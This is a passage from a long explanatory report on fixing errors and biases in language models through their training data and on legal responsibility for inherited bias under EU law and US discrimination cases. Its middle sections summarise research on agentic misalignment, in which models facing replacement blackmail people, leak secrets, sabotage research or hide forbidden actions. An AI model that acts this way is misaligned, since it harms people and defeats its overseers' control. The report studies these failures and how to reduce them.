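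The experiment can't show that early labels are better than late ones, because the models that got them earlier also got two to ten times as many. Korbak and colleagues link the benefit to the amount of feedback. A fairer test of timing would label the first tenth of the data for one model and the last tenth for another. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning, which Korbak and colleagues tried but dropped because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in their setup.

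### Knowledge the model never had

The strongest evidence for correcting the pretraining data concerns facts that a developer doesn't want a model to know. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. They repeated some of the remaining text to keep the number of training tokens the same.

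They compared these models with an unfiltered one trained with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the activations produced by hazardous text. Before any further training, the two approaches worked about equally well. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the fine-tuning did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous subjects.

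The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on the hazardous text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the post-training methods lasted. This makes sense because a filtered model has no suppressed knowledge for retraining to restore.

A model that has never seen a myth may still not know the truth, though. Besides filtering out hazardous documents, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite them with false information and added these versions late in pretraining. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subjects. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess well on the tests, and that rewriting each document separately failed to give the models a consistent set of false beliefs. In synthetic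 document fine-tuning (SDF), by contrast, every document follows the same description of the world. A developer who rewrites myths should therefore probably keep the new versions consistent with each other.

Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from pretraining data. After safety fine-tuning, these models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful output than models trained on everything. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a model can't infer them once those documents are gone. Rudeness takes no special knowledge, and a model may need examples of it to learn what to avoid. If they are right, filtering probably works less well on social bias too, since bias is more like rudeness than like specialist scientific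 knowledge.

### Can text about AI make an AI system misbehave?

Adding documents to the pretraining data might work better for behaviour. Most recent research on this concerns how AI systems treat people and their own goals, not stereotypes or factual errors. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to misbehave from the many stories and articles about dangerous AI. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI.

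The test questions describe a situation and offer a good and a bad action, such as following the developers' goals for a successor model or secretly passing on its own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training data in two of the models. The researchers held back another 1,503 questions, for which they generated no documents.

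| Pretraining data | Bad action, questions with matching documents | Bad action, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit carried over to the held-back questions. The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misbehave is weaker. A model that chose at random would pick the bad action 50% of the time, so a score of 45% might mean only that the model had no clear preference.

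All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and the effect of the good examples survived. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. However, the safety examples in post-training were mostly about toxic or dangerous user requests, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining beats fine-tuning aimed at the same problem. The model pretrained on bad examples also ended up better behaved than the one pretrained on ordinary text, which is hard to explain if models simply keep whatever attitudes they read about.

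A larger test was less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents, followed by reinforcement learning on maths, code and other reasoning tasks. On the multiple-choice questions, the good and bad documents still had the expected effects, but the effects were smaller. In realistic conversations, models trained on either kind behaved about equally well, and at least as well as a model trained on neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three did not differ significantly on average.

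OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may simply have made AI safety more prominent to the model. The researchers left out safety fine-tuning to isolate the effect of the documents, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. Still, their results suggest that multiple-choice questions make this kind of training look more far-reaching than it is.

### Documents that explain the rules

Documents can also affect what a model learns from later fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a base model on documents about different values. The first copy's documents explained a preference for certain cheeses by their low price, and the second's explained the same preference by their connection with America. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options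 in areas such as art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

The fine-tuning data fitted both explanations, and the earlier documents determined which one the model generalised from. Corrections may be ambiguous in the same way. Neutral answers to questions about women and engineering could teach a model that sex doesn't predict ability, or only that it should be careful with such questions. Documents explaining why the answers are neutral might make the first lesson more likely, but Li and colleagues didn't test this on social bias.

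They did test it on agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent harms people to protect itself or its goals. In their scenarios, a model that handles a company's email finds out that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this, for example by leaking secrets. They used only simple conversations for fine-tuning.

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B, harmful actions | Qwen3 32B, harmful actions |
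|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the principles, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference to the first model and a much smaller one to the second. On Qwen3, fine-tuning with written reasoning matched the documents when there was far more fine-tuning data, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. Documents may therefore be most useful when good fine-tuning data are scarce.

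### Training on the test and training on reasons

Anthropic faced this problem when its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chat. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI would behave. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often each version blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in test scenarios.

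| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with good reasons as well | 30 million | 3% |
| More of these cases with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

In the last dataset, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the examples look very different from the test. Training on this dataset matched the best result with about 1/28 as much data. It also gave the best overall score on a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour, whereas training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. The blackmail test alone would not have shown this difference between the two methods.

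The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing the data, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, almost as high as with no training.

Kutasov and colleagues also used SDF to train models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

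Some of their other results suggest that the training was still partly superficial. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. That gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with these methods.

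*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published seven months later by the same company, is more pessimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a statement of research priorities, not an experimental result. But his team investigates real failures, and he mentions cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

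The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that carefully chosen data can improve behaviour in some situations far from those in training, but warn that their tests can't rule out failures elsewhere. Lindsey describes what alignment training usually achieves across all of a model's behaviour.

### Is it the stage or the form of the data?

These experiments often change the timing, amount and form of the data together. Tice and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of timing. They added good examples either throughout training or only at the very end, where the examples made up half of an extra billion tokens. After post-training, the first model chose the bad action 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%. The late version used about a tenth as many examples, so starting early brought very little benefit. This also counts against the idea that the largest dataset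 always has the most influence, since the late examples were less than 0.1% of the model's training data.

Kutasov and colleagues varied the form of the training data but kept the training stage the same. They turned each document about the constitution into a conversation with the same content. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations, but the difference was small on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, while a chat example might only teach the assistant to state them. This fits the earlier finding that SDF can implant beliefs deeply in a model even after post-training.

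Training data doesn't have to be documents to change behaviour, however, because the ethical advice that worked so well consisted of ordinary chats. Like the successful documents, these chats explained why some actions are better than others.

So when a developer adds facts or values, the content and form of the data seem to matter more than whether it adds them early or late. But for removing them, no late method has matched the durability of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, except perhaps distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one, which is itself a kind of retraining.

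### What a filter misses

A filter checks each document separately, but a stereotype can come from many documents that are individually harmless. Suppose a corpus contains a million sentences about nurses, 900,000 with "she" and 100,000 with "he". None is offensive, so a toxicity filter would keep them all, and the model would still learn the association. To balance the counts by removal, the developer would have to delete 800,000 ordinary sentences. Adding or rewriting text seems more practical, but the developer would have to do it for every association they wanted to change.

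Filters can also harm the people they are meant to protect. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research indicating that filtering can amplify existing social biases. One likely reason is that classifiers flag harmless sentences that name a group, as described earlier. A filter built on such a classifier would remove much of what Muslims, for example, write about their own lives, so the model would have less text about them to learn from. Labelling reduces this loss because the text stays in the training data, but the harmless sentences would be labelled "bad".

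Another limit of filtering is that the model can still use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about the removed subject. Similarly, a model that never learned a myth could still repeat it from a web page in its prompt. But it might also use a correct document more readily, because it has no memorised answer that conflicts with the document.

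The computing time required limits who can use these methods. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, for a model far smaller than the leading ones. A developer that finds another error after filtering and training has to filter and train again to remove it the same way. Adding documents at the end takes much less computing time. If the time is proportional to the number of tokens, the extra billion tokens would have taken about 40 of those hours. Many organisations could manage that, provided they have the model's weights and can generate good documents. In the experiment, adding the documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by about two percentage points.

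## Who is responsible for errors and biases that a fine-tuned model inherits?

The organisation that could correct an error most thoroughly is often not the one whose product does the harm. Suppose a lender in the EU downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on 50,000 past loan applications and the decisions staff made on them. The tool recommends whether to approve a new application, and a loan officer decides. A year later, the lender finds that applicants with certain surnames get fewer loans than others with the same finances.

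The cause might be an association from the pretraining text, the lender's past decisions, the wording of its prompt, or a combination of these.

### What each participant can see and change

| Participant | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier, such as a publisher | Its own text | What it supplies |
| Base-model developer | Pretraining text, weights and test outputs | Everything up to release |
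| Fine-tuner with the weights | Weights, its own data and outputs | The weights, but rarely the pretraining |
| Fine-tuner using a provider's interface | Its own data and outputs | Training examples and a few settings |
| Deployer | Outputs in real use | The prompt, retrieved documents, and whether to use the model at all |
| User, here the loan officer | One recommendation at a time | Whether to follow it |

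The lender both fine-tunes and deploys the model. If it chose one with public training data, such as Olmo 3, it could also search the pretraining text, though it could hardly afford to pretrain the model again. A rejected applicant usually sees only one decision and can't detect a pattern from it.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, call the limit of what a participant can see of the supply chain its "accountability horizon". A company may know its direct suppliers and customers but nobody further along the chain. They argue that several organisations together produce a system's behaviour, which makes it hard to hold any one of them to account. Outsiders also have trouble seeing the chain, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on who supplies whom as relatively underdeveloped.

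*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996: many people contribute to a system, they treat its faults as inevitable bugs, they blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. An inherited bias is particularly easy to dismiss as a bug because nobody chose it.

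### Who could have prevented the harm?

The best argument for holding the base-model developer responsible is that it controls the pretraining data. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, filtering that data removed knowledge most durably. A correction at that stage also reaches every product built on the model, so lenders that fine-tune it don't each have to find and fix the same fault.

But the developer's advantage is mainly in removing things, since anyone with the weights can add facts or values later. The developer also doesn't know how people will use the model, and the right way to treat information about race depends on the use.

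The lender chose the use, the prompt and the fine-tuning data, and it can test the tool on realistic applications. A model with no bias could also learn one from the lender's past decisions, as happened with the biographies in Steed and colleagues' experiment. The lender would therefore still need to test the tool even if the base model were corrected.

Measuring how much each organisation contributed is not always a fair way to divide responsibility, as an invented example shows. The lender tries two base models, one with a harmful association and one without, and fine-tunes each on two datasets. The table gives the gap in approval rates between groups, in percentage points.

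| | Balanced data | The lender's past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without the association | 0 | 2 |
| Base model with the association | 1 | 9 |

The association alone causes a gap of 1 point, and the lender's data alone causes a gap of 2. The other 6 points appear only when both are present. If we add the association first, it accounts for 1 point and the data for 8. If we add the data first, the data account for 2 points and the association for 7. The measurements give no reason to prefer either order.

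They do show what each organisation could have prevented. Without the association the gap would have been 2 points, and with balanced data it would have been 1, so either organisation could have avoided most of the harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility by each participant's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The last seems the most useful here, because two organisations can each be able to prevent the same harm. Knowledge is harder to establish, because suppliers may keep risks confidential and some risks arise only when the parts work together.

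### What the AI Act requires of the model's developer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats a general-purpose AI model separately from an AI system that someone builds with it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that puts such a model on the EU market must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model information about its capabilities, limitations and training data
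- have a copyright policy
- publish a summary of the training content

These four duties mostly require disclosure. The technical documentation must describe methods for detecting biases in the data, where applicable, but none of the duties requires the developer to remove a stereotype or correct a myth. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

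The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to continue.

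Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the first two items unless the model has systemic risk. Our lender may therefore get less information about a free model's training than about a paid model's. But it has the free model's weights, so it can run tests that a paid interface would not allow.

### What it requires of the lender

The lender's tool is an AI system, and the Act classes assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Because the lender develops the system and puts it into service under its own name, it is the system's "provider" as well as its deployer. This is true however little the lender changed the model.

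Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them. The lender can do this with its own 50,000 applications, but it is less clear whether it must also answer for trillions of words of pretraining text. In June 2026, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* reported that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on high-risk systems, including on responsibilities along the supply chain.

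A deployer must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using an AI system to assess creditworthiness, according to a note on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

These high-risk rules do not apply to the lender yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and employment. A summary by the law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards. Laws on discrimination and data protection already apply to the lender.

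The Omnibus also rewrote parts of Article 25, which covers responsibility along the supply chain. If the lender had repurposed a finished office assistant for credit decisions, it would have become the provider of a high-risk system, and the assistant's original provider would no longer count as the provider of that system. Under the new wording, the original provider would still have to give the lender technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But it can avoid these duties by clearly specifying, possibly with just a sentence in its terms of use, that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

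Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or component for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers of most open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The developer of our lender's free model would apparently need an agreement with a company it may never have heard of, which seems impractical for a model with millions of downloads. The Omnibus makes breaches of these duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies.

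Since 27 July 2026, the new Article 4a has let developers and deployers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data won't do. They must not give other parties access to the data, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The permission makes it easier for the lender to find a bias, but the ban on sharing may make a deep correction harder because the lender can't send its applicants' ethnicity records to the base-model developer. It could still send the test results and invented applications that reproduce the problem.

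### When does a fine-tuner become the model's provider?

A company that modifies a general-purpose model could also take on the duties of a model provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

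If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. A company that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and data. If the original model had systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties that apply to such models. When a company fine-tunes through an interface, the Commission may consider who controls the weights in deciding who made the modification.

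A common estimate of training computation is:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of training tokens. For Olmo 3 7B, with 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens, this gives about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. If a company fine-tunes all the weights, N stays the same, so the company would reach a third of that figure after about 1.98 trillion tokens. The table compares this limit with some of the changes described earlier, assuming each was made to Olmo 3 7B with one pass through the data.

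| Change | Training tokens | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching a base model to chat with the 1,000 LIMA examples | 750,000 | 0.00004% |
| Implanting one false belief with synthetic documents | 20 million | 0.001% |
| The lender's 50,000 applications, at 500 tokens each | 25 million | 0.001% |
| Adding examples of good AI behaviour late in training | 1 billion | 0.05% |
| All of Olmo 3 7B's own post-training | 45 billion | 2% |

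The last figure is too low, because reinforcement learning also uses computation to generate answers. But even measured in days, post-training the larger Olmo 3 took only about a fifth as long as training its base model. If both stages used similar hardware, a company could turn that base model into an assistant and still stay below the limit.

The amount of computation someone uses is therefore a poor measure of how deeply they have changed a model. Tripathy and Buckmann made their mortgage model discriminate by training 5,888 parameters on 500 pairs of applications, for less than a dollar of computing time. Similarly, a 151-kilobyte program brought out most of Olmo 3 32B's measured ability in maths. Conversely, training on a trillion more tokens of ordinary web text might leave a particular stereotype much as it was.

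In the Commission's defence, it chose the criterion to decide who should document a model, not to measure bias. It expects few current modifications to qualify and leaves room to change its approach, and the guidelines aren't legally binding. Computation is also easy to calculate, while tests of how deeply fine-tuning changes a model often disagree with each other. The rules for high-risk systems will apply to our lender even if it stays below the limit.

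The gap is wider for a small company that fine-tunes a model on financial text and sells it to lenders without building a credit tool. It would be neither the provider of a general-purpose model nor the provider of a high-risk system, even though its data could have introduced the bias. From December 2027, it would at least need a written agreement with each lender. Regulators could go further and require anyone who distributes a modified model to rerun a standard set of tests and publish what changed. Such a rule would be based on the modification's effect, regardless of how much compute it used.

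### Does a right to correction reach the weights?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, used these rules to file a complaint against OpenAI with the Austrian data protection authority, because ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block certain answers about him but could not correct the date.

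Noyb filed a second complaint with the Norwegian authority in March 2025, after ChatGPT described a man as the murderer of two of his children. The story was false but included real details of his life. OpenAI had since connected ChatGPT to web search, and the chatbot no longer repeated the story. Noyb argued that the model might still contain the false data, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to fine-tune the model.

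The complaints make the difference between shallow and deep correction a legal question. If the weights contain personal data, blocking an answer may leave inaccurate data in place. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models don't store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board said that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

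Deeb and Roger's experiments suggest that a fact can remain in the weights after the model stops stating it. But the murder story is a different kind of error from a wrong date that appears on many web pages. The model may have assembled the story from unrelated associations when someone asked, in which case there is no stored falsehood to delete. Fine-tuning could make the story less likely, but so could training the model to say that it doesn't know.

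The lender has an easier task. If its tool confuses an applicant with a bankrupt person of the same name, the lender can correct its records and put the right information in the prompt. It would still have to check that the model uses this information.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for harm caused by a defect without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it non-commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable.

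These rules provide compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. They won't help our rejected applicant, because discrimination and purely financial loss don't give rise to a claim by themselves. The rules matter more for factual errors. If a health app repeats a myth that its base model learned in pretraining and a user is injured by following it, both the app's maker and the model's developer could face a claim.

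Under the Directive, a company also becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. A fine-tuning run could meet this test even if it used little compute. The test follows the effects of a change more closely than the Commission's compute criterion does, but it is harder to apply in advance.

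### Can a supplier be liable for discrimination?

The leading US case on this question is about hiring. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, in 2023, after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used the software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because its software allegedly took part in their hiring decisions. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to sue as a group. In June 2026, she also let claims under California law proceed, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

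According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the judge on 10 November 2026 to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse wider group claims over race, sex, age and disability. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that two different companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) gives 9 March 2027 as the date of the hearing on the age group. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated.

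Workday's argument is serious, because a feature may treat groups equally under one employer's settings and unequally under another's. But if the judge accepts it, applicants would have to sue separately, and a single applicant is poorly placed to detect a pattern. The supplier can compare results across many customers, which is a good reason to expect it to check for bias.

The ruling on agency doesn't free employers from liability. Mills also reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Credit discrimination comes under other US statutes, so Mobley wouldn't settle a case against our lender's supplier. In the EU, the Court of Justice took a similar view in a 2023 credit case about the German agency SCHUFA. It held that an agency that calculates a credit score is itself making an automated decision under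 the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on that score. A supplier therefore can't always avoid responsibility by leaving the final decision to its customer.

### Should auditors look inside the model?

If a model can give fair answers in a test and unfair ones in use, an audit of its outputs may miss the problem. Suppose our lender tests 1,500 pairs of applications that differ only in surname, and both applications in every pair get the same decision. The lender can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.2% of such pairs would get different decisions (3 divided by 1,500). This estimate applies only to the prompt and the kind of application it tested. Tripathy and Buckmann therefore recommend testing a model's internal representations as well as its outputs.

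Their own results show how hard it would be to set a pass mark for the internal test. Besides steering the mortgage model, they examined four of its layers with sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into simpler features. They found no features related to race, even though steering could reverse the model's decisions. The information may be spread over many features, or the tool may be too coarse. An auditor who used only the autoencoders would have missed the serious problem that steering revealed.

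A model can represent race without misusing it, so a finding from inside the model is better used to guide further testing than to fail the model. If some decisions change when an auditor shifts the model's activations about as much as a real surname would, the auditor should look for ordinary prompts and applications that have the same effect. If a thorough search turns up none, the original finding is weak evidence of discrimination.

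Tougher tests of outputs may be a better second layer. The most worrying result of the mortgage study came from a search for prompts, which needed no access to the model's activations. An auditor could also check whether the model stays fair after further training. That requires the weights or a fine-tuning interface, but a lender or a court can understand the result without understanding activations.

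Few organisations could carry out the internal tests. The base-model developer has the access and staff, but it would be judging its own product. Our lender has the weights and could hire a specialist. A lender that uses a closed model through an interface would depend on the developer. The AI Office can request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Under the Omnibus, bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation through the authority that supervises the system, but they can't run new tests with documentation alone.

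A sensible division of responsibility would have the developer test each release internally and under many prompts, while the lender tests outputs with its own prompt and applications whenever it changes something. The new Article 25 partly supports this by requiring some providers to pass on known limitations. But that requirement gives companies little reason to look for other limitations, so regulators would also need to specify which tests companies must run.
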